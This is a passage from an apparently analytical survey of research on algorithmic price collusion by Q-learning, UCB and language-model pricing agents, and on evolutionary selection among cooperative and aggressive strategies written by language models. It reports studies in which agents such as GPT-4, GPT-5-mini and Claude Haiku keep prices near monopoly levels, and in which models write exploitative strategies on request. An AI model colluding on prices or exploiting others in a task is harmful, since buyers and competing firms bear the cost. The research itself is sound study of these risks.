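Luo and colleagues ran 500 training games, which produced 1,000 policies. They measured how much each policy earned with its training partner and how much it earned against a best-responding opponent, one that knows the policy and plays perfectly against it. They then selected three groups:

| Starting policy | Earnings with its training partner | Earnings against a best-responding opponent |
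|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robustly colluding | Top third | Top third |

A meta-strategy combines one of these groups with a speed of adaptation, which for Q-learning is a learning rate of 0.5 (fast), 0.05 (medium) or 0.005 (slow). This gives nine meta-strategies, and the tenth is a fast Q-learner that starts with random estimates. The researchers left out other combinations because they were strictly dominated in preliminary tests.

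Each of the 40 meta-games used one randomly drawn policy per meta-strategy, with every pairing played from 100 starting points. Each match lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months for a seller that updates its prices every 15 minutes.

### Q-learners with equal costs

When both firms have a cost of 1, they both choose the fast colluding agent in one pure equilibrium, and the collusion index reaches about 70%. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the fast colluding agent has a 49% share, robustly colluding agents have the rest, and the index is about 50%.

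These percentages describe play after the agents have had time to adapt. Profit over the whole match is lower because it includes the early rounds. Two fast colluding agents earn 0.28 each on average, an index of about 50% instead of 70%.

Learning quickly helps the colluding agents because their starting policies are easy to exploit. The robustly colluding agents tend to do better with a low learning rate, which preserves starting policies that are already good.

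Small differences in payoff determine which agents appear in the equilibrium. To two decimal places, five of the ten agents earn 0.28 against the fast colluding agent. When the researchers tried a pool of colluding and robustly colluding agents with learning rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the maximum-entropy equilibrium contained only robustly colluding agents, with a collusion index of around 40%. The colluding agents had regrets equivalent to only two or three percentage points on the collusion scale. The evidence that firms would choose some colluding agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they would choose any particular one.

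Collusion is also weaker in shorter matches. With matches of 3,000 rounds, about a month, the equilibrium is 83% slow robustly colluding agents and 17% fast less-colluding ones. The published payoffs imply a collusion index of about 20% over the whole match, compared with 35–40% for the maximum-entropy equilibrium at 10,000 rounds. Lowering both firms' costs to 0.8 also reduces collusion, and the slow less-colluding agent becomes a pure equilibrium. Luo and colleagues attribute the reduction to a stronger temptation to undercut.

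### Unequal costs

If one firm has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.8, the low-cost firm fields a less-colluding agent, nearly always the slow one. The high-cost firm fields the slow robustly colluding agent 76% of the time and the slow colluding agent otherwise. The low-cost firm's cost advantage lets it compete, while the high-cost firm protects itself but leaves some room for higher prices.

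Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists in this setting, but judging by their payoff table, it seems to weaken without vanishing. The high-cost firm earns about 0.19, compared with 0.17 under competition, and the low-cost firm earns about 0.36, compared with 0.31. These payoffs give an index of roughly 25% over the whole match.

This is still far below the 76% that Calvano and colleagues found with an even larger difference in costs. The payoff table gives good reason to think that the gap comes from the firms' freedom to choose their agents, though shorter matches might also explain it, since Calvano's learners trained together until their behaviour settled. If both firms field the randomly initialised Q-learner, they still collude despite their different costs. The high-cost firm earns 0.28 and the low-cost firm 0.38, an index of nearly 70% within the same 10,000 rounds.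 But the low-cost firm would not field that learner if it had a choice, because switching to the slow less-colluding agent raises its profit to 0.41 and cuts its rival's to 0.17.

The analysis assumes that each firm knows the other's cost. A firm that was unsure might choose differently.

### The same agents in different pools

The randomly initialised Q-learner is a poor choice among Q-learners even when costs are equal. In the published payoffs, the fast less-colluding agent earns at least as much as the randomly initialised learner against all ten opponents, and more against six. Luo and colleagues therefore describe the randomly initialised learner as dominated.

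They also tested agents that use UCB (upper confidence bound). A UCB agent charges the price with the highest sum of average past profit and a bonus that is larger for prices it has tried less often. Their version keeps separate records for each pair of previous prices. UCB agents collude more than Q-learners. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium of a pool of 13 UCB agents, each firm earns about 0.30, an index of about two-thirds.

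When the researchers added the random Q-learner to this pool, it made up 48% of the equilibrium mixture. Its regret was zero, although eight of the 13 UCB agents had higher uniform scores. Their explanation is that trained UCB policies collude readily but are easy to exploit.

The two results are compatible because the pools share only one agent, the random Q-learner. The agent that dominated it among the ten Q-learners was not in the UCB pool, and nobody knows how that agent would do against UCB opponents. A pool with all the agents from both families could settle whether a firm should ever use the random Q-learner, and the researchers list such mixed pools as a natural next step.

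Another test changed the Q-learners' initial estimates. The optimistic agents used in all the results so far start with estimates as high as lasting collusion would justify. Their early profits usually fall short, so they lower the estimates and try other prices. More pessimistic agents start halfway between the collusive and competitive values and change their policies less.

When Luo and colleagues combined colluding and robustly colluding agents in a pool of twelve, the equilibrium in which both firms use the optimistic fast colluding agent disappeared. The new mixture consists entirely of pessimistic robustly colluding agents, 63% fast and 37% medium, and its payoffs imply an index of only about 25%.

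The twelve-agent pool also omits the less-colluding and random agents, but removing an option that nobody uses cannot end an equilibrium. The cause must therefore be the added pessimistic agents or the new sample of policies. If the added agents do have an advantage, it must be small, because several old and new agents still earn 0.28, to two decimals, against the optimistic fast colluding agent.

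That agent also has the highest uniform score in the new pool, equivalent to an index of 32%. Its regret is 0.010, or about nine percentage points on the same scale, the fourth-highest of the twelve. It does well against other optimistic agents, which make up half the pool, but earns only 0.24 against the two agents in the equilibrium. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a firm that expects cooperative rivals, but not for one that expects its rivals to have studied the same table. Its lead in uniform score is uncertain, because the runner-up is half a percentage point behind, which is less than the margin of error.

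### Language models as pricing agents

For language models, the starting policy comes from a record of earlier play in the prompt, and the speed of adaptation is replaced by a piece of strategic advice. Luo and colleagues combined two models, four histories and three prompts, which makes 24 agents:

- The models were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models from 2025.
- The history was empty, or showed play against a copy of the model, a robustly colluding Q-learner, or tit-for-tat.
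- The prompt gave no strategic advice, warned that the opponent might learn to exploit the agent, or suggested predicting the opponent's strategy and responding to it.

GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its opponent did, so the researchers dropped it. From the twelve GPT-5-mini agents, they chose six that roughly covered the three kinds of starting policy. To limit costs, they shortened the matches to 50 rounds and allowed only four prices: one below the competitive price, the competitive price, the monopoly price, and one halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

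Two agents stood out, called the adaptive agent and the plain agent here. The adaptive agent had a history against tit-for-tat and the advice to predict and respond. The plain agent had a history against the Q-learner and no advice.

| Average profit per round | Against the adaptive agent | Against the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Plain agent | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Best of the other four | 0.29 | 0.25 |

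Luo and colleagues report two pure equilibria, one for each of these agents. In their payoff table, however, each agent is the best response to the other, not to itself. The two equilibria therefore appear to differ only in which firm uses the adaptive agent and which uses the plain one. In both cases, both firms earn 0.31, an index of about 75%.

These two agents differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, and the margins of error on their regrets are nearly 0.01, so further matches could change the pairing. The other four agents have regrets of 0.047 to 0.059 against the equilibrium mixture, well beyond those margins. This is good evidence that firms limited to these six agents would choose one of the two and collude.

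Most of the agents behaved like a "grim trigger", a strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then never cooperates again. The adaptive agent, however, kept trying high prices after long periods of competition. Its matches against the plain agent and against an agent whose history was with a copy of itself gradually moved back towards cooperation. In the second pairing, the recovery was slow or incomplete, and the adaptive agent earned only 0.23 per round and its opponent 0.25, an average index of about 15%.

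#### How much six agents can show

Dropping GPT-5-nano probably did not affect the equilibrium. A GPT-5-mini agent with no history and no advice, which usually charged the competitive price, earned 0.25 against the adaptive agent and 0.24 against the plain one. An agent that always charges the competitive price is unlikely to earn more than 0.31 against either.

A bigger gap is that the researchers left out six GPT-5-mini agents. One of those agents might exploit the two winners, and the payoffs of the selected six can't rule this out. Limiting the agents to four prices may also have helped them collude, because it left them only two prices above the competitive one to coordinate on.

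Both winning agents came with a record of play against an opponent that rewards cooperation, so the result does not show that a model given only an ordinary instruction to maximise profit would collude. However, a firm could deliberately supply such a record.

### The attempt to reproduce the GPT-4 result

An earlier experiment did find collusion under ordinary instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents knew their own cost but not the demand formula. Each round they saw the recent prices, their own sales and profits, and the plans and insights they had written in the previous round.

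The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both instructed the agent to seek the highest long-run profit. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were considerably higher under the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level.

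Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars raises prices. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its next price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. This concern therefore raises prices, although the effect of a single sentence is small.

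Luo and colleagues used a similar prompt, but their agent with no history and no advice did not collude from most starting prices. They could not repeat the original experiment exactly because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-4 used in it, so they tried GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and several small Gemini models.

Other results suggest that newer models still collude. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profitability prompt and high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit corresponded to an index of 43%. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5-mini agents told to be patient also kept prices above the competitive level. Instructing them not to collude brought their prices down almost to cost.

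The set-up is a more likely explanation. Luo and colleagues gave their agents the demand formula, 50 rounds and four prices, whereas the GPT-4 agents had to learn about demand from 300 rounds of sales and could choose almost any price. An agent with the formula can calculate its most profitable reply to the opponent's last price, which may lead it to undercut. However, the template used by Luo and colleagues also warns that always undercutting risks a price war, which should discourage undercutting, and the original prompts had no such warning. Changing these features one at a time could show which of them matters.

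Fish and colleagues also ran their two GPT-4 prompts against each other. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its opponent. As with always-defect against tit-for-tat, outscoring the opponent does not make the undercutting prompt the better choice. Against a rival with the profitability prompt, an agent might earn more by using that prompt too, since two agents that both use it come close to monopoly profits.

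### Markets with several models

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents modelled on those of Fish and colleagues can keep prices high even when the goods are identical and the cheapest seller wins every buyer. Whether they do depends on how firms deploy them and which competitors they face.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four sellers and four inexpensive models, each with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, the average collusion index was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% for DeepSeek Flash and −15% for GPT-5-nano.

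The figure is negative because GPT-5-nano priced too high, not because it competed. Its average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many buyers left that profits fell below the competitive level. The index measures profit, so an evaluator needs to report prices with it. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, saw the same model move quickly to the competitive price. Their agents knew the demand formula and could not charge more than the monopoly price, whereas Lee's agents did not know the formula and could charge up to 5.

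Mixing models could raise or lower collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92%, more than either model did alone, but a market with one agent of each model reached only 2%. Lee attributes the difference mainly to opening prices and to how far each model lowers its price in response to its rivals' cuts. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and settled at the highest price, while Claude opened at 2.50 and lowered its price when its rivals did.

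In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5-nano. Gemini kept prices up, and rivals that charged a few cents less took more of the sales. If all four firms chose DeepSeek, the index would be only 24%, so its lead in mixed markets does not necessarily mean that firms should choose it.

Lee's results lack the payoffs needed for an equilibrium analysis, which would show which models firms would settle on. Four models can fill four seats in 35 distinct combinations, and Lee tested 11 of them: four with a single model, six with two agents each of two models, and one with all four models. Checking whether a market of four Claude agents is stable would require results from markets with three Claude agents and one other, and Lee tested none.

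## Selection among strategies written by language models

Equilibrium analysis assumes that people compare the available agents and pick the best reply, whereas selection models assume only that people copy the agents that have earned more so far. The outcome in selection models therefore depends on which agents are common at the start, because everyone meets them first.

Several studies apply selection to strategies that a language model writes in advance. The model receives the rules of a game and an instruction such as "be aggressive", and describes a complete strategy in words. A language model then turns the description into a program that chooses every move. One request therefore produces an agent that can play thousands of rounds with almost no computation, and anyone can inspect the program before using it. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) started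 this line of work. It used written strategies partly because language models that pick one move at a time had missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying the model's moves.

### Replicator dynamics and the Moran process

Replicator dynamics describes a population so large that chance plays no role. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of type *i*, πᵢ its average payoff against the current population, and π̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

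d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (πᵢ − π̄).

Under the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows while it earns more than the average and shrinks while it earns less, and a type that has died out never returns. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that the same equation results when people imitate better-performing behaviour with probability proportional to the expected gain.

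In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, if *x* is the share of tit-for-tat and everyone else uses always-defect, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(17*x* − 1).

This again gives a threshold of 1/17. This pattern, with two stable end states and a threshold between them, is called bistability. When one type strictly dominates the other, there is no threshold, and the dominant type grows from any share above zero. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) apply the same equation to agents that exchange messages or read each other's code.

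The Moran process, which Patrick Moran devised in 1958 for population genetics, works with a small population and includes chance. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, the simulation repeats three steps:

1. Every agent plays a match against every other agent. Its total payoff is its fitness.
2. The simulation draws one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
3. The copy replaces an agent drawn at random, with equal chances for all.

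The run stops when all agents are of one type, which has then "taken over".

If all agents have the same fitness, each of the *N* agents is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. A type that starts with *i* agents therefore takes over with probability *i*/*N*, and any takeover rate has to be compared with this baseline. When there are two types and selection matters, let *r*ⱼ be the fitness of a B agent divided by the fitness of an A agent when there are *j* A agents. The probability that A takes over from a start of *i* agents is

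(1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*ᵢ₋₁) / (1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + … + *r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*_{*N*−1}).

If every *r*ⱼ is 1, this reduces to *i*/*N*. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* shows that, for a fixed strength of selection, the Moran process turns into a replicator equation as the population grows.

### The original study

Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1) and matches of 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and did so under three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. The "refine" prompt also made the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The "prose" prompt presented the dilemma as a situation such as a trade negotiation, without the vocabulary of game theory. ChatGPT-4o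 converted all the strategy descriptions into code.

Each agent in the population has an attitude and draws one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random for each match. Each attitude is therefore a meta-strategy. Selection acts on the attitude as a whole, so one excellent strategy among the 25 cannot spread by itself.

The neutral and cooperative strategies were nearly the same. Both usually opened by cooperating and then played something close to tit-for-tat. Under the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 per round against cooperative opponents, while its aggressive strategies earned 2.09. Against aggressive opponents, the cooperative strategies earned 1.55 and the aggressive ones 1.81, so aggression was the best response to aggression. Under the other two prompts, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned less than the cooperative and neutral ones against every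 attitude. The aggressive strategies still outscored their opponents in head-to-head play, so an evaluator who counted wins would have ranked them first.

Willis and colleagues also entered the attitudes in a tournament with eleven standard strategies written by people, including tit-for-tat and random play. The aggressive attitude again did poorly. They caution that it might do better against other opponents.

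The Moran process started with twelve agents and ran 100 times for each condition. When each attitude started with four agents, aggressive agents took over in 4% to 19% of runs, below the 33% expected without selection. When the process started with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other attitudes, aggressive agents took over in 35% to 66% of runs, compared with 67% expected without selection.

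The 66% came from ChatGPT-4o with the default prompt. Willis and colleagues infer that aggression has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in this setting when a third of the population is not aggressive. With 100 runs, the estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The takeover formula gives 58%, a small disadvantage for aggression, when applied to the published payoffs with neutral agents counted as cooperative.

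### The repetition with newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, May 2026) repeated the study with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It kept the same number of strategies, the three prompts and the population of twelve, but ran each condition 500 times. Half of the conditions added noise, which gave each player's move a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite one in every round.

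Unlike in the original study, each provider's own model converted that provider's strategies into code. Results may therefore partly reflect how well a model programs, which complicates comparisons between old and new models.

These are some of the aggressive takeover rates:

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
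| Baseline without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refine | 23% | 29% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, refine | 4% | 25% | 28% | 60% |

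In ten of the twelve published payoff tables, the cooperative attitude strictly dominates the aggressive one, earning more against all three attitudes. In the other two, which are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose and refine prompts, aggressive strategies do better than cooperative ones against aggressive opponents.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, the dominance is clear:

| Payoff per round | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
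|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.000 | 1.893 | 1.861 |
| Cooperative | 1.890 | 2.982 | 2.988 |

The aggressive takeover rate rises from 2% to 12% when the population starts with eight aggressive agents instead of four, even though the strategies are the same. An aggressive agent is still less likely to be copied than a cooperative one, but when there are eight of them, a run of luck can eliminate the other four agents. The takeover formula, again with neutral agents counted as cooperative, gives 2% and 13%.

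The rates also depend on how the simulation turns payoffs into fitness. If every agent received an extra 10 points per round whatever it did, cooperation would still strictly dominate aggression by the same margins, and the equilibria would not change. But the fitness of the two attitudes would be proportionally much closer, and the formula's aggressive takeover rate from the aggressive-majority start would rise from 13% to 56%. Traulsen and Hauert describe the usual way to represent this, which is to set fitness at 1 − *w* + *w*π, where π is the payoff and *w* is the strength of selection. A takeover rate of 12% therefore depends on both the payoffs and a modelling choice about how strongly people respond to them.

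The harm done by a takeover of "aggressive" agents varies. With the refine prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earn 2.43 per round against each other, compared with 1.00 under the default prompt, because rewriting made them much more willing to cooperate. They take over more often, but the resulting population earns over 80% of what full cooperation would bring. Willis and colleagues had warned that self-criticism could be dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more viable, but these payoffs suggest that much of the extra viability comes from the strategies being less aggressive.

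### A threshold in the starting mix

The prose prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a payoff table in which neither attitude dominates:

| Payoff per round | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.290 | 1.796 |
| Cooperative | 0.985 | 2.574 |

Leave the neutral agents out and let *x* be the share of cooperative agents in a large population. On average, a cooperative agent earns 2.574*x* + 0.985(1 − *x*), and an aggressive one earns 1.796*x* + 1.290(1 − *x*). The cooperative agent's lead is

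0.778*x* − 0.305(1 − *x*) = 1.083*x* − 0.305,

which is positive when *x* is greater than 0.305/1.083, or about 28%. Under replicator dynamics, cooperation spreads from any share above 28% and disappears from any share below it.

In a population of twelve, 28% would be between three and four agents, but the real threshold is higher because an agent doesn't play against itself. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2011) gives the corrected average. With *i* cooperative agents, each of them meets *i* − 1 cooperative opponents, while each aggressive agent meets *i*. The cooperative agent's lead is then

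[2.574(*i* − 1) + 0.985(12 − *i*) − 1.796*i* − 1.290(11 − *i*)] / 11 = (1.083*i* − 4.944) / 11.

This is positive only when *i* is at least 5. With four cooperative agents among twelve (33%), aggressive agents still earn slightly more, but in a large population the same share would be enough for cooperation to win.

In a small population, however, being below the threshold does not settle the outcome. Chance can carry four cooperative agents to five, and from there selection works in their favour. Here are the results of the takeover formula beside the published rates:

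| Aggressive takeovers | 4 of 12 aggressive, formula | Equal start, simulated | 8 of 12 aggressive, formula | Aggressive majority, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | – | 67% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 22% | 24% | 64% | 65% |

The formula comes close even though it treats neutral agents as cooperative, so the starting numbers and the payoffs explain nearly everything in these two tables.

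Aggressive agents took over in 65% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they made up eight of the twelve agents at the start and would have taken over in 67% of runs with no selection at all. With 500 runs, the standard error is about two points, so 65% shows no advantage for aggression. It also doesn't show that the attitudes are equally good, because aggressive agents earn more at the start of the run and less once cooperation has spread, and the two effects roughly cancel out. If only two of the twelve agents were cooperative, the formula would give aggressive agents 86%, against a baseline of 83%. From the equal start, they took over in 24% of runs, well below the baseline of 33%. The same payoff table can therefore support the claim that selection favours cooperation, aggression or neither, depending on the starting mix.

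### What noise changes

Noise raised the aggressive takeover rate from an equal start in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The effect on tit-for-tat shows why. Two copies normally earn 3 each per round, but when moves sometimes go wrong, one accidental defection starts a series of alternating retaliations. A second accident can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common, so each copy earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round.

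Willis and colleagues measured a similar loss. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies from the default prompt played each other, noise lowered their payoff from 2.99 to 2.07. Against cooperative opponents, their lead over aggressive strategies fell from 1.57 points to 0.62. This weakened selection for cooperation, and from an equal start, aggressive strategies took over 15% of the time, up from 4% without noise. The researchers suggest that noise also hides aggression, because a strategy cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident and may be slower to retaliate.

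The 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with noise and an aggressive majority is five times the 12% without noise, but about three standard errors below the 67% baseline. In this condition, only Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose and refine prompts exceeded the baseline, at 77% and 73%. In the other ten combinations, noise removed most of cooperation's advantage, but there is little sign that it gave aggression an advantage.

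### One set of 25 strategies

Running the Moran process 500 times averages out luck in copying and replacement, but every run uses the same 25 strategies for each attitude. If the model wrote another 25 cooperative strategies, the payoffs would change, which would shift every run in the same direction. Zúñiga Bolívar accepts that the conclusions apply to these sets of strategies and not to everything a model could write.

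A single strategy can affect the results. If one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 25 cooperative strategies had earned one more point per round against aggressive opponents, their average would have risen from 0.985 to 1.025, and the threshold for cooperation in a large population would have dropped from 28% to 25%.

An accident in the May study suggests how large the error can be. In the first version, the set for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the refine prompt held seven strategies instead of 75, and Zúñiga Bolívar later replaced it with a full set. The corrected paper gives two rates for this model's aggressive takeovers starting from an aggressive majority, 52% in the results table and 62% in the discussion. The table most likely still uses results from the incomplete set. If so, a new set of strategies changed the rate by ten percentage points, about three times the standard error of the difference between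 two such rates, although a set of seven is an extreme case. The same mismatch is why cooperation is reported as the most common outcome in nine of the twelve equal-start conditions in one part of the paper and ten in another.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested part of this error in an August follow-up, *Not a Monolith*, which applied the protocol to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 and used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all their strategies into code. A different model then reconverted eight of the 75 strategies in each set. This changed the outcome shares by 2.8 points on average and 5.6 at most. In five of the twelve conditions, it changed whether cooperative or neutral agents took over most often. Cooperative and neutral agents behave almost identically, so this is unsurprising, and a count of "cooperative" outcomes that leaves out neutral ones means little.

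The rate of aggressive takeovers was steadier. Under the default prompt and an equal start, it was 9% for DeepSeek, 8% for GLM, 2% for Kimi and 1% for Qwen, and the new conversion changed these rates by at most four points. Four of the six differences between models were statistically significant, but the tests accounted only for variation between runs. The new conversion changed the code for about a tenth of the strategies and kept their descriptions, so entirely new sets of strategies could move the rates further. A better-supported result is that, from an equal start without noise, aggression did not usually win with any of the four models' strategies. The average rate was 5%, the same as for the four models in the May study.

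An evaluator could estimate the remaining error from matches already played by resampling the strategies, as Li and Wellman's negotiation study did with random seeds. The evaluator would draw 25 strategies with replacement from each attitude's set, recompute the payoffs and run the selection again. Generating several fresh sets from the same model would be a stronger test, because resampling cannot produce a kind of strategy that the first set lacks.

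### Hundreds of agents

In a second study from the King's College London group, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (February 2026) reported that newer models tend to produce worse collective results than older ones when agents put their own gain first.

The three games each last 20 rounds and have 4 to 256 players. In each round of the public goods game, a player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a fund, which is doubled and divided equally among all players. With *n* players, a contributor gets back only 2/*n* of its unit, so each player earns more by keeping it, even though everyone earns 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the collective risk game, every player receives 2 if at least half contribute, and players who don't contribute also keep the value of their unit. The third game is a shared fishery. If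 everyone shows restraint, the stock recovers fully and each player earns 2 per round. If everyone fishes heavily in the first round, each earns 4 once and nothing afterwards.

Six models wrote 512 strategies for each game under each of two attitudes, "collective" and "exploitative". Three were current models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) and three were open models (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B).

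#### Comparing the strategies' behaviour

Willis and colleagues ran each program against every possible history of opponents' moves in a short four-player game and recorded how often it cooperated. They then measured the distance between a model's collective and exploitative strategies, in units of the spread within each set. In the public goods game, the distance was 1.6 for Gemini and 1.4 for Claude but only 0.1 for Mistral, whose strategies were almost the same whichever attitude the prompt requested.

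#### Mixing attitudes within one model

The second analysis put different numbers of collective and exploitative strategies from one model into a group and measured the average payoff. In the public goods game, groups of only Claude's exploitative strategies defected throughout and earned the minimum, while DeepSeek R1's exploitative groups still did well. In the fishery, when most strategies in a group were not collective, Claude, Gemini and GPT came close to the worst outcome, while Llama and Mistral did better. But when all strategies were collective, only Claude achieved the best possible outcome at every group size.

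These results only partly support the claim about newer models. Mistral's good results with "exploitative" prompts largely reflect its failure to follow them. A model that follows instructions will do more harm when asked to exploit and may do more good when asked to cooperate. Differences in reasoning do not fully explain the pattern, because DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was the most robust in the public goods game. Llama and Mistral also failed to turn some of their strategy descriptions into working code, so their final strategies were probably simpler than described.

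#### Selection among models and attitudes

For the third analysis, 512 simulated users each chose one of twelve combinations of model and attitude. In each generation, the agents played in groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users kept their choice and their strategy. The others copied someone's choice, with a probability proportional to payoff, and then had a 10% chance of a random change. A simulation ended when one combination reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations.

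| Game | Most common option, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Most common option, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude, exploitative (100%) | 20% | Claude, exploitative (100%) | 12% |
| Collective risk | Claude or GPT, exploitative (50% each) | 52% | Claude, exploitative (100%) | 20% |
| Fishery | Gemini, collective (91%) | 73% | Claude, exploitative (98%) | 5% |

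The percentage after each option is the share of the 100 simulations in which that option was the most common at the end. Welfare measures where the average payoff falls between the lowest and highest possible values. In groups of four, no option ever reached 75% of the population, so Claude had the largest share at the end of every public goods simulation but never took over.

Users in this model can see what others earned and switch freely. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow the spread of successful exploiters.

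### Why the results disagree

Zúñiga Bolívar's May paper notes the tension with the February study and suggests that the selection rule or population size might explain it. The published results can be used to test these and other explanations.

GPT-5.4 Mini produced results on both sides of the disagreement, so differences between models are not the main cause. It had the strongest cooperative results in the May study, where aggressive agents took over in 2% to 12% of runs from an equal start without noise. But in a revised version of the study by Willis and colleagues, which simulated groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini's "selfish" strategies made up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk game.

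Population size alone cannot be the cause either. A larger population reduces the role of chance, so the attitude with the higher payoff wins more reliably. In most of the May payoff tables, the cooperative attitude has the higher payoff. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's default payoffs and 120 agents instead of 12, an aggressive takeover from a two-thirds majority would be almost impossible.

The number of players in each match matters much more. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that stops cooperating cuts a defecting opponent's payoff from 5 to 1. In a public goods game with 64 players, withdrawing a one-unit contribution lowers every other player's payoff by only 2/64, or about 0.03, whether they contribute or free ride, so retaliation has almost no effect on its target. Contributing one unit also lowers the contributor's own payoff by more in a larger group, by a net 0.97 with 64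 players compared with 0.5 with four.

Cooperative players are also more likely to end up in a group together by chance, and benefit from one another, when groups are small. If half the population is collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective players. For a group of 64, the chance is about 5 in 10²⁰. Willis and colleagues give this as one reason why collective strategies won the fishery in groups of four, and it fits the collapse in groups of 64 under the same selection rule.

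The selection rule affects the size of the result but not its direction. In the revised version, users compare payoffs in pairs and copy more often when the gap is larger. Willis and colleagues varied how strongly the gap affects copying. In the public goods game with weak selection, collective strategies' share of the population fell from 53% in groups of four to 23% in groups of 64. With selection 16 times as strong, it fell from 18% to 4%.

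The pool of opponents probably contributes too. In the Moran studies, a model's aggressive strategies meet only strategies written by the same model, most of which retaliate. In the February study, Claude's exploitative strategies can profit from generous strategies written by five other models. About 45 of the 512 users change their choice at random in each generation, which keeps reintroducing generous strategies, whereas a type that dies out in the Moran process never returns. Running the February simulation with one model at a time, and without random changes, would show how much this matters.

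The two lines of work also measure different outcomes. The February claim about newer models concerns how much a group earns when its members are exploitative, while the May result concerns which attitude survives. Under the default prompt, the May payoffs are consistent with the February claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earn 1.00 per round against each other, compared with 1.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and GPT-5.4 Mini's earn 1.02, compared with 1.81 for ChatGPT-4o's. The other prompts give mixed results, and the change in who converted the code makes the comparison less exact. But a strategy that keeps defecting can do badly in two-player matches, where its opponents punish it, and well in large groups, where they cannot.

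Welfare can be high even when selfish strategies survive. In the revised fishery with groups of four and strong selection, only 12% of the population ended up with collective strategies, yet welfare reached 94%. Most users had settled on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's "selfish" strategies, which cooperated enough in small groups to keep the fish stock alive.

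## Populations that exchange messages or read each other's code

In the selection studies described so far, an agent could judge its opponents only by their moves. If agents can also exchange messages or read each other's programs, the same types of agent can earn different payoffs, and selection may favour a different type.

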